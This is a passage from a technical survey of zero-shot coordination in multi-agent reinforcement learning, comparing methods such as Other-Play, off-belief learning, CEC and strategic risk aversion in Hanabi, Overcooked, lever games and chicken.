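The experiments do not show which approach is better, because Feng and colleagues did not compare BiDist with hidden rewards, and none of these Overcooked studies tested reversal. Distant Tomato would be a good place to compare the approaches. A researcher could reverse a copy of an onion-cooking agent and count how many tomato soups it delivers.

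## Hanabi and the lever game: conventions with no reason behind them

An agent that plays hawk in chicken or prefers tomatoes in Overcooked wants something its partner may not want. Partners can also clash when neither cares which convention they follow, like two walkers who have learned to pass on different sides. In such cases, designers can try to stop an agent from forming an arbitrary preference, instead of preparing it for the preferences of other agents.

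### Ten levers

Hu and colleagues introduce their method, Other-Play, with a simple game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They receive the lever's reward if they choose the same one and nothing otherwise. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Self-play settles on one of the nine better levers and scores 1 in training, but chance determines which one. Agents from separate runs therefore match with probability 1/9, so their average cross-play score is about 0.11. They would have earned 0.9 if both had chosen the tenth lever, the only one that a stranger can single out.

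Choosing the tenth lever, like stopping in the corridor, makes sense only if the partner might do the same. Suppose the partner chooses it with probability q and otherwise picks one of the other nine levers with equal probability. The tenth lever then earns 0.9q on average and each other lever earns (1 − q)/9, so the tenth is better when q exceeds about 0.11.

### Practising with a relabelled copy

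Other-Play uses the *symmetries* of a game, which are ways to relabel its states, observations and actions without changing the rules or rewards. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but swapping the tenth lever with one of them is not, because their rewards differ.

At the start of each training game, the algorithm draws a random symmetry for each player and shows that player the game under the new labels. The players choose, the algorithm translates their choices back into the original game, and the policy learns from the reward. Training thus looks for the policy π that maximises

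average over symmetries φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where J is the expected return, π₁ is the first player's part of the policy and φ(π₂) is the second player's part after relabelling.

An agent that always pulls "lever 3" now does badly even with its own copy, because the copy's lever 3 could be any of the nine. They match once in nine games, just as strangers would. The tenth lever keeps its place under every relabelling, so two agents that choose it always match. If the policy chooses it with probability q, its score is

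0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9,

however it divides its other choices. The best score is 0.9, at q = 1, but there is also a minor peak of 0.11 at q = 0. An agent that starts by choosing evenly among all ten levers has a q of 0.1, just below the dividing point of 0.11, so small training steps could lead it to the wrong peak. Hu and colleagues did not run into this problem. Over 30 runs, their Other-Play agents learned to use the tenth lever and scored 0.9 both in training and in cross-play.

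### Hanabi

The main test was Hanabi, the card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The team must play each colour in order and gets a point per card, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, spends one of eight hint tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number, or discards a card to regain a token. The game ends early if the team plays three cards out of order.

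Because hints are scarce, players benefit from giving them extra meanings. A pair might agree that "these are red" also means "play your newest card". Blue would work just as well as red, since relabelling the five colours in any of the 120 possible ways leaves the game unchanged. This isn't true of the numbers, because players must play them in order.

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to a strong self-play method called SAD. They also tried an extra task in which the agent learns to predict whether each of its own cards is playable. They trained 12 agents per method, using four network designs, and averaged the scores:

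| Method | With training partner | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four self-play scores are almost the same, so they would not have revealed the problem. Other-Play raised cross-play by about 13 points with almost no loss in self-play. The extra task, which does not use symmetry, raised cross-play even more. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards.

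Relabelling colours rules out a convention that treats red differently from blue, but agents can still use any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". One Other-Play agent learned this convention. The smallest networks cooperated almost perfectly with partners from other training runs, while larger ones developed more varied strategies and did worse.

The researchers also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all three lives in 45% and 85% of those games respectively. Relabelling may not account for the whole difference, because the Other-Play agent also used the extra task and the self-play agent came from earlier work.

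Population play was less convincing than its scores suggest. Two separately trained populations of four agents scored about 23.5 among their own agents and 20 with each other. But they used colour hints in quite different ways, and played well together mainly because they seldom gave such hints.

### Two solutions that clash

Hu and colleagues argued that designers who share a learning method but no labels cannot do better than Other-Play. Treutlein and colleagues formalised this setting as the *label-free coordination* problem. Each designer receives the same game with randomly chosen labels, trains a team on it, and sends one member to play with the other designers' agents. They found that Other-Play can fail because its objective may have several best solutions that are incompatible with each other.

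Their example has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players gain 1 point if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. Relabelling means they can only choose at random in the first round, but each player then sees what the other chose. If they matched, they can both refer to "the lever we both just pulled", however the levers are relabelled. They can then both repeat that lever or both switch to the other one. If they didn't match, they choose at random again.

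Two repeaters or two switchers average 0 in the first round and 0.5 in the second. But when a repeater meets a switcher, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the pair averages −0.5. If half the training runs learn each plan, cross-play averages 0, compared with 0.5 in training. When Hu and colleagues added only Other-Play in Hanabi, a gap of more than 8 points remained. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that it may have the same cause.

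The proposed fix is a shared tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains several Other-Play policies, scores them all with the same formula, and keeps the one with the highest score. The formula first numbers the levers in the order they appear in a game, so that their labels don't affect the score. A pair that repeats its lever produces the sequence 0, 0, and a pair that switches produces 0, 1. A neural network with fixed random weights then turns each sequence into a number that is arbitrary but the same for every designer.

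The rule works only if each designer's pool contains the favoured plan. If training finds both plans equally often, a pool of two policies will lack the favoured one 1 time in 4, and a pool of eight will lack it 1 time in 256. With pools of 32, cross-play scores in the experiments came close to the best possible.

Treutlein and colleagues proved that this repair solves the label-free problem, but they rejected it as an answer to zero-shot coordination because designers who agree on a network's random weights have agreed on an arbitrary convention in advance. The researchers proposed a stricter setting, in which designers may share general ideas for an algorithm but not code, parameters or random seeds.

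Most studies use an easier test, pairing agents from repeated runs of a single program. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked whether this makes Other-Play look better than it is. They built 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, a cooperative game that other researchers proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, and kept the 11 that played competently. Pairs of agents from the same version scored 4.89 on average, and pairs from different versions scored 4.85, which is not a meaningful difference. However, one team wrote all the versions, so they vary less than versions written independently by different designers would.

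### Taking hints literally

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) tries to remove the convention itself. Its agent interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had acted at random, while assuming that both players will act sensibly from now on. If the partner points out a green card, the agent still learns that the card is green. But it doesn't also take the hint to mean "play it", because a random player would have been just as likely to give the hint if the card were useless.

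During training, the agent uses a second network to guess which cards it might hold if its partner had played at random. It then works out what its next action would earn with those cards. This procedure provably has a single solution in turn-based games, so separate runs should reach the same policy. In the Cat and Dog game described earlier, self-play agents from different runs won 10 points if they read the light the same way and lost 10 if they didn't. Off-belief agents removed the wall and took the guaranteed 5 points.

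In Hanabi, such an agent scores almost 21 without conventions. Designers can then repeat the training, with the first agent taking the place of the random player. The second agent assumes that its partner gives useful hints, the third builds on the second, and so on. This brings conventions back, but in the same order in every run. The next table compares these agents with Other-Play agents, using several kinds of partner:

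| Agent | Training partner | Other runs | Number-hinting agent | Colour-hinting agent | Imitator of human play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The number-hinting agent also came from Other-Play, which explains why the Other-Play agents did so well with it. *Off-Team Learning*, by Cui, Hu and colleagues, extends off-belief training to games with other partners, so that the agent handles unfamiliar play better. Agents trained this way scored 24.30 in cross-play.

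Ordinary self-play has since done slightly better. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained agents using PPO with a bonus for randomness, then had them always take their most probable action in the test. Making the bonus five times as large raised the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48. Much of the poor cross-play in Hanabi therefore came from one training setting. The researchers also prove that in an idealised setting, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which treats symmetric options alike.

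Neither of these methods would solve the lever game, though. If a partner chooses evenly among all ten levers, the tenth is worth 0.09 and each of the others 0.1. A large randomness bonus keeps the partner's choices close to even, so the tenth lever never becomes the best choice. Off-belief learning has no single solution when players move at the same time, but designers can impose an order. The second player then assumes that the first chose at random and rejects the tenth lever for the same reason. In both cases the agents are left with nine equal levers and a score of 0.11.

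Forkel and colleagues found a similar failure in a version of Cat and Dog where revealing the animal carries a large penalty. Alice stops revealing it because Bob still acts partly at random and may guess wrong even after seeing it.

### Why symmetry cannot settle chicken

Other-Play and competing methods keep an agent from forming arbitrary preferences, while training with shifted partners prepares it for preferences that others have already formed. For example, Other-Play agents learned to rely on number hints because colours are interchangeable, and they scored only 4.05 with a partner that relied on colour hints. They had trained only with relabelled versions of themselves, so they had never met a partner like this.

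Practice with shifted partners has the opposite weakness. In a single round of the lever game, an agent that has practised with partners preferring each of the nine good levers can't tell which lever its new partner prefers, so it earns 0.11 on average. Over many rounds, it could learn to copy its partner's last choice, which earns 1 per round after the first if the partner always picks the same lever. But if two agents that both copy start on different levers, they will swap levers every round and never match.

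Other-Play can't solve chicken because hawk and dove aren't interchangeable. Two doves earn 3 each and two hawks earn nothing, so swapping the labels changes the game. With no actions to relabel, Other-Play becomes ordinary self-play, which assigns the roles arbitrarily.

The two *players* are interchangeable, however, and Treutlein and colleagues' version of Other-Play swaps them too. This removes the arbitrary roles, but it also removes the best outcomes, which require identical players to act differently. In a single round, identical players can't beat the 3.06 that a shared policy earns with the team reward.

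If the game continues, one player may by chance play hawk while the other plays dove. They can then keep those roles or exchange them each round, and both plans average 3.5 per player, so they face the repeat-or-switch problem again. If the hawk keeps its role but the dove switches, both play hawk and earn nothing. If the hawk switches but the dove keeps its role, both play dove and earn 3 each. The tie is harder to break than in the lever game because the current hawk gains from keeping the roles and the current dove gains from exchanging them.

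### Coordinating on what stands out

People often solve such problems with information that the payoffs leave out. The economist Thomas Schelling called the choices they reach this way *focal points*. For example, when people try to name the same number between 1 and 100 as a stranger, many choose 1, 50 or 100. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 language models similar questions from earlier studies of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the instructions asked for coordination, the models they examined most closely did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Asking for the most culturally relevant answer helped, but more reasoning did not.

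The researchers also used a bargaining game in which interests partly conflict, as in chicken. Two players sit at different places on a board and decide who gets each disk. If they agree on who gets it, that player receives the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. Paired with the recorded choices of students, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a fixed rule that gives each disk to the nearer player. Distance thus gives one player a visible reason to give way, which the payoffs of chicken do not.

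A focal point can also compete with a higher-paying option. In a lever game for language models by Hayler and colleagues, one lever pays 1.01 and another has a big red arrow. When the models wrote programs to play the game, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs. Alphabetical order is just as fragile because it depends on the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

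The same researchers gave every model a shared instruction to avoid any convention or assignment of roles that could just as well be reversed. This is close to a verbal version of Other-Play. With the instruction, GPT-5.2 failed less often in five of nine games and Grok 4.1 Fast in six. But it also kept the models from forming useful conventions during a game. In chicken, for example, it would rule out making one player the hawk.

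Language models may still share some habits that separately trained agents lack. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Hanabi teams that combined Grok 3 Mini with the weaker o4-mini scored between the two models' self-play results. This was only one pair of models, and Hayler and colleagues found clashing conventions in a smaller version of Hanabi.

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces MATE, a method that lets agents find a focal point as they play. It is for games where all the options remain interchangeable, so Other-Play has no distinct option, like the tenth lever, to choose. Each agent's network attends to parts of an image of the scene, and its partner receives a map of that attention at the next step. MATE relabels the game as Other-Play does, and also trains each agent to attend to the objects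 its partner will soon attend to.

In the simplest test, two agents have seven steps to settle on one of five cards before each chooses in private. Self-play agents always matched with their training partners, but with unseen partners they matched only 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Other-Play agents matched at the chance rate with both. MATE agents matched 87% of the time with their training partners and 82% with unseen partners.

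MATE also had the highest cross-play scores in two harder games. In the first, where two agents must collect apples together, MATE scored 0.45 and self-play scored 0.23. In the second, a version of Overcooked where only one chef sees the recipe, MATE scored 132, self-play with a large randomness bonus scored 125, and Other-Play scored 117. However, the uncertainty in self-play's 125 is larger than MATE's 7-point lead.

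Only MATE agents can see where their partner is looking, which gives them an advantage in these comparisons. But that information alone was not enough. When the researchers passed on the attention maps without training agents to follow each other's attention to objects, the card scores fell to chance. Card scores with strangers also fell to chance when the researchers removed the relabelling.

MATE needs a program that identifies the relevant objects during training, and every partner must transmit its attention, which an agent from another designer would not normally do. Benintendi and colleagues have not tested it with people. MATE also rewards agents for focusing on the same thing, which suits the card and apple tasks but not chicken, where the players need to do different things. As a next step, the researchers suggest training agents to attend to different objects so that they can divide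 the work.

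## Results that point to other causes and remedies

The methods described so far prepare an agent for partners with other conventions or preferences, or keep it from forming arbitrary ones itself. Several recent studies suggest that agents also fail with unfamiliar partners for simpler reasons, or that training can make them more robust without using partners with different preferences.

### Situations the agent has never seen

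Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that most of the failures in the standard Overcooked kitchens happen because agents face situations they never met in training. Suppose a chef trains only with copies of itself, and none of them ever leaves a plate on a side counter. If a stranger leaves one there, the chef may get stuck, even though both are trying to make the same soup.

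A variant of the Cat and Dog game illustrates the idea. Alice sees one of the two animals and presses any one of N buttons, which lights one of 2N numbered bulbs. Whichever button she presses, an odd number means one animal and an even number means the other. Bob can therefore always win by checking whether the number is odd or even. Self-play agents still failed with partners from other runs. Each Alice had settled on particular buttons, so each Bob learned the meaning of only a few bulbs. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

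A change in which button Alice favours counts as a preference shift, but it doesn't change Bob's best response, because one policy is best with every Alice. A random partner therefore gives Bob all the variety he needs. In chicken, a random partner isn't enough, because the best response depends on the partner.

To test the idea in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten more by self-play from unusual starting points. They repeatedly paired the agents in the second group with one another, saved every tenth state of those games, and started later training games from the saved states. Each agent still trained only with copies of itself, so the second group saw the situations that strangers create but never learned from playing with a stranger. Both groups trained for the same number of steps. The table shows their average scores.

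| Kitchen | Ordinary, own copy | Ordinary, other agents | Saved states, own copy | Saved states, other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |

After extra practice with copies, the gap between playing with a copy and playing with another agent shrank by 87% in Forced Coordination, 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring. This suggests that clashing conventions are not the whole problem, because copies share their conventions and practice with them should do little to prevent clashes with other agents.

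The case is weakest in Coordination Ring, where the convention is easiest to see because the chefs have to agree on a direction to walk. A gap of 71 points remained there. The agents in the second group also drew their starting points from the same collection of games, which may have led them to form the same habits. Those games involved the agents that were later paired in the test, so the experiment is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for preparing agents to play with real strangers.

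Unfamiliar states may also explain why half-trained partners helped FCP so much, since they leave onions and plates in odd places. The two explanations overlap in Distant Tomato, the kitchen where every self-play pair cooked onions. A pot with two tomatoes is an unfamiliar state that saved games between onion cooks would never contain, but it arises only because a partner prefers tomatoes.

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the standard kitchens are a poor test of coordination. In their new version of the game, chefs see only nearby squares, and in the new test kitchens only one chef can see which recipe to cook. In one of these kitchens, the informed chef can reveal the recipe by putting the right ingredient in the pot, and training from saved states raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112. The method helped much less where a pair would normally agree on a private signal. The score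 rose from −55 to −17 in a small kitchen of this kind and fell from −12 to −16 in a larger one, although the agents earned about 160 there with their own copies. (Scores can be negative because the game deducts points for some actions.) Other-Play and FCP also scored far below 160 with strangers in the larger kitchen.

### Many kitchens and one partner

Changing the environment is another way to show an agent unfamiliar states. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called CEC, which trains agents only with copies of themselves but varies the layout from game to game.

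Their simplest example is the dual-destination game. Two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid, with two green squares at equal distances from both. Every step costs a point, and an agent gains 3 points per step while the two stand on different green squares. A game lasts 100 steps. A perfect pair needs three steps to get into position and then earns 3 − 1 = 2 points in each of the other 97, for a total of

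−3 + 97 × 2 = 191.

Dividing by 200, the total for 100 such steps, gives a score of 0.955.

As in the corridor, separate self-play runs can settle on opposite conventions, so agents from different runs may both head for the same square. FCP agents can learn to take whichever square their partner leaves free, but they fail when the squares move. CEC agents train with random positions for the squares and for themselves. They scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners in the original layout, which was excluded from their training. The shortfall is about 5 points per game, roughly what they would lose by arriving a step or two late.

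Random layouts probably help because a memorised route no longer works, so the agent has to watch where its partner is going. The agent also needs a memory, since CEC agents without a recurrent network never reached a positive score. CEC did less well when the researchers added a second pair of squares, which gave the agents four ways to succeed. In a fixed layout with the extra squares, CEC scored 0.40 with unfamiliar partners and FCP scored 0.25.

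For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, and they excluded the five standard ones from training. In the standard kitchens, CEC agents still had a higher average cross-play score than self-play, FCP and E3T agents that had trained there. In 100 newly generated kitchens, FCP and E3T agents scored zero.

The researchers also tested the agents with 80 people in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. CEC scored higher than FCP but lower than E3T. People rated CEC agents as the most adaptable and the least frustrating, and collided with them least often. The researchers noticed that these agents readily got out of the way, which sometimes lowered the score.

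In the cross-play comparison from *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, by contrast, CEC did worse than FCP in most kitchens. CEC scored about the same in both studies, averaging 131 over all five kitchens in the first and 132 over four of them in the second, so the disagreement may come mostly from how well each group's FCP agents learned to play.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the CEC study, found a clearer limit to CEC. It used a foraging task in which both agents must go to the same one of two goals and stay there, much as the walkers in the corridor must pick the same side. CEC agents coped well with new goal positions, but their scores dropped with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with varied partners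 as well as varied layouts. A rule such as "meet at the upper goal" works in every layout, so changing the layout need not remove it. CEC agents also kept different habits in Overcooked, where some preferred to carry an onion clockwise in one corner of Coordination Ring and others preferred anticlockwise.

Zhang and colleagues' method, CECP, therefore uses both kinds of variety. It builds a pool of partners from several CEC agents, as FCP does from self-play agents, and trains a new agent with them in many kitchens. The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner will do. In a study with 73 people, it scored significantly higher than CEC, FCP and the other methods tested.

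Jha and colleagues had earlier tried combining varied kitchens with partners that act partly at random, and the average score in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspect the added noise required a larger network and longer training. Partners from separate runs have stable habits that an agent can learn to recognise, which may be why the later attempt worked. But CECP mainly learned to recognise skill. Its internal state showed whether a partner came from an early or late stage of training, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it did not capture a partner's specific intentions.

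### Rotating teammates and a null result

Training with more varied partners does not reliably improve teamwork. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind*, built an unusually diverse population of Overcooked partners and found that training with it made coordination with unseen teammates worse. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the members of each population act in the same state. CoMeDi's partners differed the most, but CECP's agents did better than CoMeDi's.

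In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) go further and question whether varied teammates are necessary. In their task, two drones chase moving targets and two observers help the drones see them. In the baseline, independent PPO (IPPO), four agents with separate networks learn together. In the alternative, each position has three policies that learn by different algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN), and every training episode draws one policy for each position. They then replaced a teammate with a policy trained by DDQN, an algorithm not used to train either group.

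| Training | With training teammates | With a DDQN teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 125 ± 142 | 129 ± 154 |
| Rotating teammates | 153 ± 157 | 175 ± 180 |

The rotating method scored 45 points (35%) more than the baseline with the new teammate. LeRoy and Kolb consider the difference statistically insignificant because the standard deviations are large and overlap, and they conclude that the baseline generalises about as well.

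The conclusion doesn't follow, because a standard deviation describes how much scores vary from game to game, not how precisely the average is known. The precision also depends on the number of games, which LeRoy and Kolb do not report. If each method played n independent games, the standard error of the difference is

√((180.29² + 153.70²)/n) ≈ 237/√n.

The same 45-point difference can then mean quite different things:

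| Games per method | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|
| 20 | −59 to 149 |
| 100 | −1 to 92 |
| 500 | 24 to 66 |

With 20 games, rotation could be much better or somewhat worse than the baseline. The difference becomes significant at about 106 games, and at 500, rotation would clearly be better.

To show that the two methods perform about equally well, the researchers would first have to choose a difference too small to matter, such as 13 points (10% of the baseline's score), and then show that the true difference is very probably smaller. With scores this variable, that would take about 900 games per method, even if the two averages were identical. If each method had only one training run, more games would measure those two runs more precisely but show little about the methods themselves.

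The baseline's own scores are more informative. It earned 125 with its training teammates and 129 with the new one, so it shows no sign of depending on the habits of its training partners. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that the agents avoided such dependence because their teammates kept changing during training. But self-play partners in Overcooked also change, and agents there often fail with strangers. Perhaps the drone task offers few conventions to disagree about. A teammate trained by another algorithm may also have learned much the same behaviour, in which case the test contains no preference shift.

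### An agent that expects worse

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, leave the kitchens and partners alone and change what the agent tries to maximise. Their agent prepares for a partner that behaves somewhat worse than its actual training partner. If x is the agent's strategy, y is its partner's, and U is the agent's expected payoff, the agent maximises

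min over p of [U(x, p) + D(p‖y)/τ].

An imaginary adversary chooses the strategy p that hurts the agent most, subject to a penalty for departing from y. The penalty is the KL divergence D, which reverse distillation also uses. A larger τ reduces the penalty for a given departure, so the agent becomes more cautious. The objective also includes a bonus for randomness, which the calculation below leaves out.

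Take the Melting Pot version of chicken and a partner that plays dove 90% of the time. The cautious values of the two actions are:

| Caution τ | Value of dove | Value of hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.90 | 4.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.87 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 2.84 | 2.24 |
| Very large | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The agent switches from hawk to dove when τ passes about 0.73. Dove guarantees 2 points, more than any mixture of the two actions guarantees, so the agent is safe against hawks but forgoes 2 points against a committed dove. The agent needs no prior information about hawks, because the adversary moves towards whatever would lower the agent's score most.

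The method requires a training partner that sometimes plays hawk. If the partner never does, the penalty for imagining a hawk is infinite, and the agent keeps playing hawk however cautious it is. The method therefore magnifies small risks already present in training but cannot add new ones. The bonus for randomness helps because it keeps every action at least slightly possible.

Qu and colleagues' main theorem about unequal effort covers two-player games in which the players share a reward and each also has a private cost for its own action. They measure *free-riding* by the difference between the two players' costs. They prove that for any amount of free-riding, enough caution rules out every equilibrium with more than that amount. Halving the amount can require four times as much caution.

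Chicken fits this description. Suppose the shared reward is 6 for two doves, 5 for one dove and 0 for none, and each player who plays dove loses 3. This gives the usual payoffs, with the hawk as the free-rider. With enough caution, the equilibria with one hawk and one dove disappear, so independent training runs can no longer assign the roles differently. The loss is half a point per player, because two doves earn that much less on average than a hawk and a dove.

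Qu and colleagues trained a real adversary for each agent. In a small kitchen where every move had a private cost, independent PPO always produced one worker and one idler, and two idlers from different runs achieved little together. Cautious agents both worked, earned more in training, and did about as well with new partners. In a game of tag, they earned slightly less than ordinary agents in training but almost as much with new partners as they had in training. They also lost less with new partners in a small version of Hanabi. Simply making policies more random, which had worked well in full-size Hanabi, did not produce robust agents in the kitchen or in tag. The researchers compared their method only with independent PPO, so how it compares with methods that use varied partners is unknown.

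They also trained pairs of small Qwen language models to solve school mathematics problems by debate. Each model answered alone, then revised its answer twice after reading both models' latest reasoning. The researchers paired models of different sizes that had been trained by the same method, and counted a problem as solved only if both final answers were right. Cautious training raised this joint accuracy in all six pairings. Five gained 2 to 4 percentage points, and one rose from 71% to 85%. Cautiously trained models also did better by 2 to 8 points when paired with an untrained Llama model.

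Training curves indicate that the method changed how the models handled their partner's arguments, not how well they reasoned alone. But a partner that makes mistakes is different from one with different preferences, so the debates test robustness to bad advice more than robustness to a preference shift.

### Recognising the partner and switching

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* proposes an agent that infers what kind of partner it has and switches to a suitable policy, rather than being cautious with every partner. (Theory of mind is the ability to attribute intentions and beliefs to others.) The method, TBS, still needs a varied pool of partners, which it creates by giving agents random extra rewards, much as HSP does.

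TBS sorts the pool by how well its members play together. For two pairs of agents A and B, similarity is

(score of A₁ with B₂ + score of B₁ with A₂) / (score of A₁ with A₂ + score of B₁ with B₂).

Pairs that lose nothing by exchanging members have a similarity of 1, and two corridor pairs that walk on opposite sides have a similarity of 0. TBS groups similar pairs and trains one specialist policy for each group. It also trains networks to predict a partner's next goal, such as fetching an onion. One network learns from all partners, and each of the others learns from a single group. During a game, TBS uses the specialist for the group whose network's predictions best match those of the network trained on all partners, and it can switch specialists at any step.

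A signalling game shows why several specialists might be better than one policy trained with everyone. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters. Bob can guess the number, gaining a point if he is right and losing one if he is wrong, or he can pass. He then learns the true number. A single policy for Bob could handle all 24 ways of matching the letters to the numbers by passing whenever a letter is new and remembering what it meant. This would earn about 12 of the 16 possible points on average. In the experiment, however, the single policy struggled as the number of training partners grew, while TBS continued to adapt. Since a rule that works with every partner exists, the difficulty seems to lie in learning it.

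TBS matched or beat a single policy in six of seven Overcooked kitchens when agents could see everything, and in all seven when they could not. It also gained more than the single policy from a larger pool of partners in Counter Circuit. The test partners were new agents made with the same kind of random rewards as the training pool, and no people took part.

### Facing a committed hawk

The five approaches change different parts of training, and only two of them have a clear way to handle a hawk that never gives way:

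| Approach | What it changes | Would it help against a committed hawk? |
|---|---|---|
| Gessler and colleagues | Starting states | Only if the saved games contain hawks |
| CEC | Environments | Uncertain |
| Rotating teammates | The teammates' learning algorithms | Only if one of them learns to be a hawk |
| Strategic risk aversion | The objective | Yes, if training partners sometimes play hawk |
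| TBS | Inference about the partner | Yes, after the first encounter, if its pool contains hawks |

Unfamiliar states cannot explain a clash between two hawks in the plain matrix game, because both players face the same payoff table every time. Starting states matter more in the video game, where an agent could begin with a partner that has already collected red items. But saved games between doves would not include such a partner, and a dovish copy of the agent put in that partner's position would probably go back to collecting green items.

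Varied maps could even give copies new ways to divide the roles, such as a rule that whoever starts nearer to the red items plays hawk. A committed hawk ignores such a rule, so an agent that follows it would clash with the hawk whenever the agent starts nearer. The CEC agents' habit of stepping aside for people is more encouraging, but they learned it in a game with a shared reward, where stepping aside does not give the partner a larger share.

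Strategic risk aversion works even in a single encounter, when the agent has no time to learn about its partner. Over many encounters it does less well, because the agent keeps playing dove even with a partner it could have exploited. TBS can adapt over many encounters but is weaker in the first, because it picks its first policy at random. With a hawk specialist and a dove specialist to choose from, it would clash with a committed hawk half the time in the first encounter, and could then switch to dove. Starting with dove would avoid that clash. If hawks and doves are equally common, this would not lower the average first payoff, and the worst first payoff would rise from 0 to 2.
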